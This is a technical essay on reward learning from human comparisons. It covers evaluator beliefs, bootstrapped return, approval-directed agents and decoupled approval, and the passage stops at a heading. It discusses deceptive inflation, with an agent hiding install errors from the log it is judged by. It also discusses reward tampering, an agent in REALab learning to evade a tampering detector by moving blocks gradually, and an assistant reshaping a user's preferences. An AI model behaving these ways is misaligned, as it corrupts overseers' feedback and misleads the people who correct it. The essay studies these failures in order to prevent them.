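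If an algorithm assumes bootstrapped return, it estimates $r$ and $V$ separately, and $V$ doesn't have to agree with the true map. It can separate them by using comparisons between clips that end on the same square. Suppose one clip runs from square 3 to square 4 and the other from square 2 to square 4. Whatever the evaluator expects to happen after square 4 counts equally for both, so she will choose the shorter clip 73% of the time whichever map she believes in. The algorithm can infer from this that a step costs 1 point. Clips that end on different squares then reveal her forecasts. She treats square 1 as 2 points better than square 4, when it is really 3 points worse. The algorithm can leave this error in $V$ and use only $r$ and the true map to send the robot right.

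### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that goals and beliefs can be separated in this way if two axioms hold. They call the result the Alignment Theorem.

Under Axiom 1, there is a reward function such that, between any two lotteries over infinite trajectories, the person prefers the one with the higher expected total reward. Since infinite sums may not converge, Marklund and Van Roy compare discounted totals and let the discount factor approach 1.

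Axiom 2 connects these preferences to her preferences between clips. It requires her to have in mind a policy $\pi$ and a set of transition probabilities $P$ such that, for any two clips $h$ and $h'$,

$$h\succeq_\partial h'\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb P_{\pi,P}(\cdot\mid h)\succeq\mathbb P_{\pi,P}(\cdot\mid h').$$

The left side is her preference between the clips, and the right side has the lotteries she would get if each clip continued as she imagines. $\pi$ and $P$ can be wrong, but the long-run share of time she expects the agent to spend in each state must not depend on where the agent starts.

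Under these axioms, some pair $(r,V)$ accounts for all her preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return, and the $r in any such pair represents her preferences between lotteries. An algorithm that fits all her preferences therefore can't learn the wrong goals, even if her beliefs are false. The learned $r$ may differ from hers by a constant at every step, but this is harmless when all trajectories are infinite.

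The theorem holds even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Faultless comparisons of single trips could not show whether route A or route B was better, but Marklund and Van Roy allow clips of any length. A long clip can include a route's fast and slow trips in proportion to their probabilities, so it can serve the same purpose as a lottery. Ten days on route B, seven fast and three slow, take 125 minutes of travel, while ten days on route A take 100. A faultless evaluator will pick the recording of A if she scores trips by $-t$, and the recording of B if she scores them by $-\log t$.

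Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One believed that the walls were solid and the other that the robot could pass through them and reappear on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but even with only 25 squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was much slower when the evaluators' forecasts were large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips ended on the same square.

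Showing people complete trajectories also reduces the influence of forecasts, because it leaves less to predict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences between whole trajectories instead of segments, to reduce the problems caused when an algorithm assumes the wrong model of human choice.

### Where the axioms fail

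An evaluator who followed the instructions of Christiano and colleagues perfectly would break Axiom 2, because she would ignore the future and $V$ would be zero everywhere. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 2 gives $-1$, and she compares a clip that has only reached state 1 with one that has moved on from there to state 2. She prefers the longer clip because it scores 1 and the shorter one scores 0. But no imagined future could justify this preference, since moving to state 2 is the worst thing that could have happened next. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding a fictitious state with zero reward, which every clip enters after it ends. The axiom then holds, and the learned rewards are still correct for the real states.

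The condition on long-run behaviour is harder to get around. It requires the evaluator to believe that the events in a clip have only temporary effects. If a clip shows a robot breaking something that nobody can repair, she may expect every later step to be worse, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the evaluator has one fixed idea of how the environment works. A real person may be unsure and learn from the clip, for example by seeing the robot hit the wall. Finally, they assume that the evaluator's rewards depend on states she can see.

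### When the assumed score is wrong

Separating the evaluator's goals from her beliefs also depends on her judging clips by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy analyze what happens when the algorithm assumes she uses one score but she uses another. The table shows whether, given unlimited comparisons and the true transition probabilities, the algorithm would learn a reward function that matches her goals.

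| Score the evaluator uses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is never worse than the alternatives here, but it doesn't help if the evaluator judges by regret and has false beliefs.

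The row for true beliefs extends theorems by Knox and colleagues, who showed that advantages can stand in for rewards. In the row of seven squares, the total advantage of a route is minus the number of steps it wastes, so the shortest route is still the best. This no longer holds if she calculates the advantages with the wrong map. She would then give a robot that pushes against the left wall an advantage of zero at every step, and a robot that heads right from square 2 a negative advantage. Even with true beliefs, the method can be fragile in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reports that Knox and colleagues found that agents did badly on a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

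Most reward learning assumes partial return, so the bottom left cell of the table matters most. Suppose the evaluator judges by bootstrapped return and compares single moves that start from the same state. The moves differ only in where they lead, so her choices depend only on her value function $V$. Marklund and colleagues prove that an algorithm assuming partial return will learn $V$, up to a constant, and use it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

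They show how harmful this can be in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a neutral state that earns nothing. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 15, and takes the agent to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which earns, say, 20 points and sends it back to the neutral state. The best the agent can do is always try to leave the neutral state and then go straight on to the goal. A full cycle then takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step.

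An evaluator with perfect foresight values the stepping stone at 16.8 points more than the neutral state, and the goal at 18.9 points more. If the algorithm treats these values as rewards, staying on the stepping stone earns 16.8 per step, while completing the cycle earns only

$$\frac{16.8+18.9}{17}=2.1.$$

The agent will stay on the stepping stone forever and lose 1 real point at every step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, the same thing happens if the learned reward is 87% true reward and 13% value. The evaluator has made no forecast error, but the algorithm treats something she wanted as a means as if she wanted it in itself. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching a key.

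### Could the same method work for plans?

Marklund and Van Roy's argument suggests that an evaluator's goals and beliefs would be harder to separate when she compares plans than when she compares clips, though they do not discuss plans themselves. A clip shows part of what happened, and the algorithm can cancel out her forecasts by using clips with the same ending. When she judges a plan, nothing has happened yet, so her whole score depends on her forecasts. They make a related point about learning goals from a person's actions. Actions alone need not show whether she got what she wanted, so separating her goals from her beliefs may take stronger assumptions.

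Suppose the commuter scores a trip of $t$ minutes as $-t/5$ and chooses between the two routes according to the Bradley-Terry model. She expects B to take 7.5 minutes, so she scores it at $-1.5$, compared with $-2$ for A, and chooses it 62% of the time. An algorithm that assumes she knows the true odds could explain this by lowering its estimate for the 10-minute trip from $-2$ to $-3$, which is her true score for a 15-minute trip. Another algorithm could keep the correct values and infer that she believes B has a 0.9 chance of being fast. Both explanations fit her choices perfectly, so asking her about A and B again would not distinguish them.

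Comparisons of recorded trips could help the algorithm separate what she values from what she believes about the odds. If her mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, these comparisons show that a 10-minute trip is worth 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1. Her answers about the plans then imply that she values B at 0.9, and from this the algorithm can work out her belief about the odds. The algorithm could also ask her how often she thinks B is fast, or state the odds in the plan, although she might not believe them. Plans that share an uncertain step could serve the same purpose as clips with the same ending, if that step adds the same amount to both scores. These are all inferences from the theory for clips, and they become less certain when a plan has many possible outcomes that nobody has listed.

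### Rewarding what looks good

So far the evaluator has seen everything inside the clip. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when she sees only part of it. The agent goes through a sequence of states $\vec s$, but she sees only observations $O(\vec s)$, such as the lines in a log file. From these she forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and she judges the sequence by the total reward $G$ that she expects under that belief:

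$$G_{\rm obs}(\vec s)=\mathbb E_{\vec s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s')\big].$$

If the algorithm assumes she saw everything, it learns $G_{\rm obs}$ instead of $G$. Training then favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\rm obs}$, which Lang and colleagues write as $J_{\rm obs}$, rather than the one with the highest average $G$, the true average $J$.

They measure the evaluator's errors by how much she overestimates or underestimates each sequence:

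$$E^+(\vec s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\rm obs}(\vec s)-G(\vec s)\big),\qquad E^-(\vec s)=\max\big(0,\,G(\vec s)-G_{\rm obs}(\vec s)\big).$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has both a higher average $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\rm obs}$, meaning that the human overestimates it more and it looks better to her. It shows overjustification if it has both a lower average $E^-$ and a lower $J$, meaning that the human underestimates it less but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

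Their main theorem covers environments where each state always produces the same observation. It shows that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

### A hidden error message

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for CUDA, and loses 5 if an installation fails. It can also suppress error messages during the installation, but then it loses 6 points for a failure. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers are installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure.

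The table gives the true value $J$ and the apparent value $J_{\rm obs}$ of the agent's options in two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log contains no mention of CUDA.

| After installing the drivers | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true / apparent | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true / apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $1$ / $-2$ | $1$ / $-4.4$ |
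| Install CUDA and log any error | $3.5$ / $3.5$ | $-2.5$ / $-2.5$ |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | $3$ / $4.5$ | $-3.4$ / $-2.9$ |

In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors. But a hidden failure, worth $1-6=-5$, looks the same to the evaluator as stopping after the drivers, worth 1. She thinks the two are equally likely, so she scores that log $-2$, while a logged failure scores $-4$. In this example of deceptive inflation, hiding errors looks better than logging them but is worse, and she overestimates its value by 1.5 points on average.

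In the second case, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator is now so suspicious that she scores the resulting log at $-4.4$. This leads to overjustification, where the option that looks best is to attempt the installation openly, even though it usually fails, because doing so proves that the agent isn't hiding anything.

More suspicion is therefore only a partial remedy. With these rewards, hiding errors no longer looks better to her than logging them once her suspicion exceeds 5 in 6. But if the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, stopping is the best option, and no level of suspicion makes stopping look best to her.

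The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and the odds of each outcome, and reasoned perfectly. If she knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, she would recognise that a log without CUDA meant failure and score it at $-5$. Her judgement of the policy would then be correct on average. Lang and colleagues point out that such an evaluator wouldn't need to observe anything, because she could work out the policy's expected reward directly. They consider this case unrealistic, but it suggests that showing the agent's plan alongside the recording could reduce observation errors, as long as the agent followed the plan.

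### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the algorithm knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, it could interpret her answers correctly, but Lang and colleagues show that it might still be unable to identify the return function. Her answers depend only on average returns under her beliefs, so they can't distinguish two return functions whose averages are the same or differ only by a constant.

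In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, she will give the same answers whether she values every success at 10 points or values an ordinary success at 0 and one with suppressed errors at 20. An algorithm that settled on the second pair of values would train the agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues tested an algorithm that was given the evaluator's beliefs in four simulated cases where the standard method had failed. It found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

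Their method also requires a probability for every possible sequence of states, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with features, which are the general properties of a trajectory that a person cares about. If $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present in trajectory $\xi$, and $R_\omega$ is how much she likes it, the true return is

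$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega.$$

The evaluator, however, judges an observation $o$ by the features that she believes are present, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$:

$$G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

For the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, $\lambda$ would be 0 for "grasped the object" and $\epsilon$ would be 1. An algorithm given these values would credit the evaluator's approval to grasping instead of to placing a hand in front of the camera. The formula also covers an evaluator who sees everything but can't understand it, such as someone who wrongly believes a mathematical proof is correct. It could presumably describe plans too, with $\epsilon$ standing for the features the evaluator expects a plan to produce.

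Lang and Forré show that her feedback determines the return function if her beliefs about the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur in the environment. The algorithm can work without her exact list of features by using a different belief model, as long as this model can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that her true belief model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this preliminary proposal.

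The algorithm may also be unable to see the true state, such as the intentions of a person using a chatbot. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study this case in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their algorithm has to infer the state from what it observes, using a learned model of the environment, before it can fit a reward function to people's comparisons. Any error in the model affects the state estimate at every step, and the resulting errors can build up.

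Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if

$$\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1.$$

Here $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action in two different states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). For example, if $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.5, $\kappa_P$ has to be above 0.6, so the effect of past states must fade quickly. When the condition holds, the accumulated error is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the bound on the error added at each step, or five times that bound when $\alpha=0.8$. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

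Their bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts, which come from having too few comparisons, from the faulty model of the environment, and from a correction that keeps the calculation stable. Collecting more human comparisons shrinks the first part toward zero but does not correct the model of the environment.

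## Arguments about what training on each judgement rewards

Collecting more comparisons also gives an agent more opportunities to learn what the evaluator gets wrong. Training makes behaviour that scored well more frequent, so a few wrong answers from the evaluator can teach the agent a bad habit. If a robot scores well after accidentally blocking the camera, it will block the camera more often, even if it doesn't understand the evaluator or intend to mislead her.

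The habits a system learns depend on what the evaluator judges. When she judges plans, her score depends on what she expects after reading a description, so training rewards descriptions that raise her expectations. A navigation system could win approval for route B by mentioning that the trip sometimes takes 5 minutes and leaving out that it sometimes takes 30. If the score never depends on the actual trip, a slow trip won't lower it.

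When the evaluator judges realised trajectories, the agent isn't rewarded for raising her expectations. Training rewards the agent for changing the world so that it looks good to her, and often the easiest way to do that is to do the task well. But the agent can also get reward by changing the record, as with the suppressed error messages, or by changing the evaluator. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. If it learns to maximise the satisfaction she reports, it may gradually change her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

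### The winner's score is too high

Choosing the option with the best score exaggerates its quality even if nothing is trying to mislead anyone. Suppose an agent has 100 plans whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score for each plan is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's average score is

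$$2.51\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Only a fraction $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the variance in the scores comes from true quality. A plan with score $s$ is therefore worth $s/(1+\sigma^2)$ on average, which makes the winner worth

$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

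When the evaluator's errors are larger, the highest-scoring option looks better but is actually worse. The same calculation applies to 100 recordings, since it doesn't depend on what the evaluator is scoring. The two formats differ in how large the errors are and where they occur, because evaluators can wrongly predict what a plan will lead to or misread what a recording shows.

Using more evaluators helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four people's scores reduces an error of 2 to 1, which raises the winner's true quality from 1.1 to 1.8. Averaging doesn't help if all four read the same false traffic report or watch through the same badly placed camera.

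An evaluator who knows how unreliable her scores are can also correct them. If one plan scores 2 with an error of 0.5 and another scores 3 with an error of 2, the formula gives them expected qualities of 1.6 and 0.6, so she should choose the plan with the lower score. When the error is the same for every plan, the correction lowers her expectations but doesn't change which plan she chooses.

In this model, considering more plans always helps. With 10,000 plans and an error of 1, the winning plan scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7. The evaluator will be more disappointed than she would be with 100 plans, but she will still get a better plan.

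That changes if a few plans fool her badly. Suppose one plan in 1,000 always scores 10 but is really worth $-5$, while the others behave as before with an error of 1:

| Plans considered | Chance that a deceptive plan is among them | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $-2.3$ |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | $-5.0$ |

A little searching now improves the result, but a lot almost guarantees the worst one. It's hard to know in advance which model is closer to the truth, because an evaluator who could recognise the deceptive plans would not score them 10.

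### Agents that aim for good evaluations

Some AI safety researchers conclude from this kind of problem that nobody should build an agent whose goal is to find highly rated plans. For example, one travel assistant might want its user's trips to be short, while another wants her to believe that its plans lead to short trips. They will usually recommend the same route. But if she has a false belief about the traffic, the first has a reason to correct it, while the second has a reason to exploit it. The second will also become better at finding such mistakes as it becomes more intelligent.

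Replacing the user with a better judge makes the second assistant's task harder but doesn't change its goal. Its designers would put work into an agent that looks for ways to fool the judge, and more work into a judge it can't fool.

The argument covers evaluations of states and trajectories as well as plans. An agent that wants good ratings for recordings of its behaviour has the same reason to look for recordings that fool the evaluator. The argument also applies to hypothetical evaluators. If an agent wants the plan that a panel of experts would rate most highly after a year of study, it has a reason to look for plans that would fool the panel, even though the panel will never meet and the agent cannot tamper with it.

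The researchers who make this argument do not object to rating an agent's behaviour during training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent want rewards. The robot trained to do a backflip may simply have learned how to do one. The researchers also accept some kinds of planning. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that seems best is relying on her judgement, but she isn't searching for whatever would impress her most.

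One reply is that planning requires some kind of evaluation. An agent with a new problem has no earlier solution to copy and often no true reward to check its ideas against, so it has to estimate how good each plan is. This is true but consistent with the objection, which applies only when the agent's goal is a high estimate. Even the assistant that wants short trips has to estimate how long they will take.

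Another reply is that the evaluations only have to be accurate for the plans the agent actually considers. If it considers only 10 plans in the example above, the deceptive ones hardly matter. But if those plans come from a system trained on the evaluator's earlier approvals, much of the search may already have happened during training. If that training made deceptive plans 100 times more common, a set of 10 would contain at least one of them 65% of the time.

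The evaluator could also look at the reasoning behind a plan. The instruction "take route B at 8:10" gives little information on its own, but the agent's written reasoning might show whether it chose B because of the traffic or because it knew the user likes the view. This would reduce the errors, provided that the reasoning actually led to the plan.

The most serious reply is that an agent with its own goal can end up with the wrong one. Suppose the trainers reward an assistant for short trips but time them with a clock that the assistant can reset. The assistant may then learn to want low readings on the clock. To prevent this, the trainers have to judge correctly what the assistant did in training, which is difficult for the same reasons as judging a plan.

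Defenders of direct goals answer that they only have to solve this problem once, in training, while an agent that wants good evaluations also needs an evaluator that it can't fool at any point while it runs. Their opponents think that any method good enough to give an agent the right goal would also be good enough to evaluate its plans. They also point out that people often don't know what goal they want an agent to have, and that an evaluator who is unsure can prefer plans that help her find out.

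Neither side has shown that its approach is safer overall, but there is a practical difference between training and use. People who compare recordings to train an agent can stop once training ends, although any bad habits the agent has learned will remain. If they instead approve every plan before the agent acts, they are exposed to the selection effect for as long as the agent is in use.

### Approval-directed agents

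The best-known proposal for judging actions in advance comes from Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from clips. Christiano (2015), in *Abstract approval-direction*, describes an agent that picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a)=\text{how good the operator would consider } a \text{ to be, upon reflection.}$$

He contrasts an approval-directed agent with one that maximises a utility function. The utility maximiser can choose an action that its operator would never endorse, as long as the action leads to an outcome with high utility. The approval-directed agent would avoid that action even if it was the best one. At chess, for example, it would play the moves that its operator considers good, which may not be the strongest. It can therefore make good decisions only if its operator's opinions are good and it can predict them.

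Rating actions should make the operator's mistakes less damaging. An operator who rates actions carelessly will get a careless agent, but probably not one that pursues a mistaken goal and resists correction, because she would disapprove of the resistance too. She also doesn't have to decide what the whole future should look like before she switches the agent on. She only has to judge the next action, and earlier agents can help her as the decisions become harder.

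How far this avoids the selection effect depends on the number of possible actions. If a car can only accelerate or brake, the agent has little chance of finding an action that fools the operator. But if an action can be a three-paragraph message, the agent has a huge number to choose from, and some may seem much better to the operator than they are.

The operator's ratings also have to show how much better one route is than the other, even when she knows which is better. Suppose she has seen today's traffic report and knows whether route B will be slow, but the agent only knows the odds. If she rates the better route 1 and the other 0, the agent will choose B, for the same reason that B won most comparisons of single trips. If she instead subtracts one point for each minute of travel, the agent will choose A.

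Uesato and colleagues define approval more generally. In state $s$, a human's approval $\delta(s,a)$ is higher for $a_1$ than for $a_2$ if she would prefer the agent to take $a_1$. She already considers the long-term consequences when she judges an action, so the agent can optimise her approval myopically, always taking the action with the highest expected approval and ignoring any approval it might get later. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.

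Myopic optimisation gives the agent no reason to act now to get better ratings later. For example, it wouldn't flatter the operator to make her later ratings more generous, although it might flatter her if she approved of flattery. MONA, a later training method, also combines myopic optimisation with approval that takes long-term consequences into account.

### Can an evaluator find good plans by ranking bad ones?

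An approval-directed agent has to come up with a good plan before anyone can approve it, and researchers disagree about whether human feedback can teach an agent to do this for difficult problems. Suppose that only one plan in 100 million is good and that an expert needs 10 hours to assess each one. She could expect to read for about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, before finding a good plan. Until then, the agent would get only rejections, which would give it very little to learn from.

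Optimists reply that an expert can give useful feedback before she sees a good plan, by saying which of two bad plans is better. In the backflip example, the early clips would probably all have received the same answer if the evaluator could only say whether each one showed a successful backflip. She could instead guide the robot towards a backflip by picking the clip that looked more like one. An expert could do the same with plans, or point to the step where a plan goes wrong. With a reward model trained on her answers, she wouldn't have to read most of the plans.

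Sceptics accept that this would help, but don't think it would help enough. A contractor needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, while the expert would need 20 hours to compare two plans, about 18,000 times as long. At that rate, the 900 comparisons used for the backflip would take 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work for one person. That is feasible for an important problem, but if the agent needed 100,000 comparisons, they would take 1,000 working years.

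The sceptics also doubt that small improvements will always lead to a good plan. It's easy to check whether a password guess is right, but a wrong guess usually gives no hint about what to try next. Similarly, it's easy to tell that a self-driving car has crashed, but much harder to train one that never crashes. The agent may also have a systematic reason for proposing bad plans, in which case ranking them might only teach it to propose the least bad plans of the same kind.

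The optimists think that for most, though not necessarily all, of the problems that come up in machine learning, a reliable way of recognising good answers can be turned into a way of producing them with enough engineering. The backflip supports this view for tasks where partial success is easy to see. It is weaker evidence about plans, because an expert may be unable to tell whether a flawed plan is close to a good one or only resembles it.

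Using a model to predict the expert's opinions would save a lot of time, but it would also strengthen the selection effect. An agent could check millions of plans against the model, and both the model and the expert would tend to overrate the winner. The expert would have to keep reading some of the winning plans to notice when this happened.

### Asking about one action and taking another

Having an evaluator judge each action before the agent takes it prevents one kind of manipulation, because an action can't tamper with a judgement that she has already made. Uesato and colleagues describe a simple system of this type, in which the agent sends a supervisor a text description of each proposed action and waits for a score before acting. They consider the system impractical because the agent would have to wait for a human at every step. Their alternative, decoupled approval, is meant to have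 a similar effect without the wait.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Training uses the approval to make $k$ more or less likely. Because the approval arrives after the agent has carried out $a$, that action can corrupt it, but whether this happens does not depend on $k$.

As an example, suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent asks about the action it has just taken, so working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupled approval and a policy that tampers half the time, the average scores are

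$$\text{work: } 1+0.5\times 10=6,\qquad \text{tamper: } 0+0.5\times 10=5.$$

Both scores are too high by the same amount, so working keeps its true lead of 1 point and training makes it more common.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds a number $c_{s'}$ that depends on the new state $s'$ but not on the question. They use a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ that makes $k$ more likely, in proportion to the score. Since the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average adjustment is

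$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. This leaves the adjustment the agent would have made without any corruption. The proof doesn't require the supervisor to recognise tampering.

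There is also a version for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. This version needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the agent can still end up tampering.

To test the method, they used REALab, a set of simulated 3D environments in which the agent can physically interfere with its own feedback. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, it collects small apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs:

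| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

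The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Ordinary approval already removed most of the tampering, which suggests that myopic optimisation accounts for much of the reduction. An agent trained with ordinary approval would throw a block if it came across one while collecting apples, but it didn't go looking for blocks. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result depends on the task. If a single action could start a long series of events, myopic optimisation might not be enough.

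The tampering detector shows how training can defeat an evaluator that seemed reliable. The detector, a neural network trained on examples of tampering, caught every episode with tampering when Uesato and colleagues tested it on a standard agent it had not been trained on. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode if the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. This agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

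Decoupled approval can still fail when an action is self-aggrandizing, which Uesato and colleagues define as raising the score specifically for questions about that same action. Suppose that tampering in the earlier example adds 10 points only when the question is about tampering. If the policy tampers half the time, tampering scores 5 on average and working scores 1, so training encourages tampering. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, tampering's average score falls below 1 and training discourages it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can work when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

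A misleading plan raises its own score in much the same way, even if it is never carried out. The description misleads the evaluator when she reads it, so sampling a different action for the agent to take doesn't protect her. Decoupling removes a reason to tamper with feedback, but the agent still has an incentive to write descriptions that raise her expectations.

It may also make her judgements less accurate. Uesato and colleagues point out that a supervisor who has to approve an action the agent didn't take can't see what it would have led to, so she has to predict it. Their theory assumes she predicts correctly. Their experiments used a neural network trained on the true rewards to give the approval, so they don't show how well a person would do.

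## Experiments in which people compare completed behaviour

Unlike Uesato and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues tested their method with people. In parallel runs, they replaced the contractors with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The difference between the runs shows how much relying on human judgement reduced performance.

### People against a perfect judge

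On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their performance was less stable. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one of the program's. People did better than the program with Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

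These tasks were easier for people to judge because the researchers had removed the penalty for torques, which people couldn't see. The results show that people can convey a goal when they can see whether the agent is meeting it, but they don't show what happens when part of the goal is invisible. A written plan could have described the forces involved, although a caption under each clip could have done the same.

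The seven Atari games were harder. On most of them, agents trained on 5,500 human answers did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 answers from the program, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 program answers, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors may have made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate too many answers on similar situations.

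In *Qbert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, agents that learned from people never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game can be confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, agents trained on people's answers did better than agents trained on the true reward with the same kind of learning algorithm. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it gets little true reward to learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

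Rewarding progress trapped the agent on the stepping stone in Marklund and colleagues' example. In *Enduro*, a car that keeps making progress presumably ends up overtaking others, so rewarding progress as if it were the goal did no harm.

If a reward model learns to reward promising situations, that doesn't prove the evaluators were making forecasts, either. With a reward model trained on 1,400 of the program's answers, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the model assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. The program's answers didn't depend on anything after the end of a clip, so if this explanation is right, the model assigned that reward because of how the neural network generalised.

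Besides the backflip, the researchers taught agents two other behaviours for which no reward function existed. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in *Enduro* learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers, who understood the method, made the comparisons for all three behaviours themselves, and contractors might have needed more. OpenAI reports that writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

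### How much to show

Christiano and colleagues also had people compare single frames on the robot tasks, and the results were much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips generally provided much more information per clip but much less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that proportional range, 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games.

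In earlier experiments, Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average. The tasks were also very different, so this doesn't show that short clips would have been better for Akrour and colleagues.

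Like a clip, a plan takes some effort to evaluate however short it is, because the evaluator has to understand the situation before she can judge any of the steps. Plans are harder to shorten than clips, because a plan without its last steps may leave out the reason for the first ones, whereas a clip without its ending still shows real events.

### Endless rallies in *Pong*

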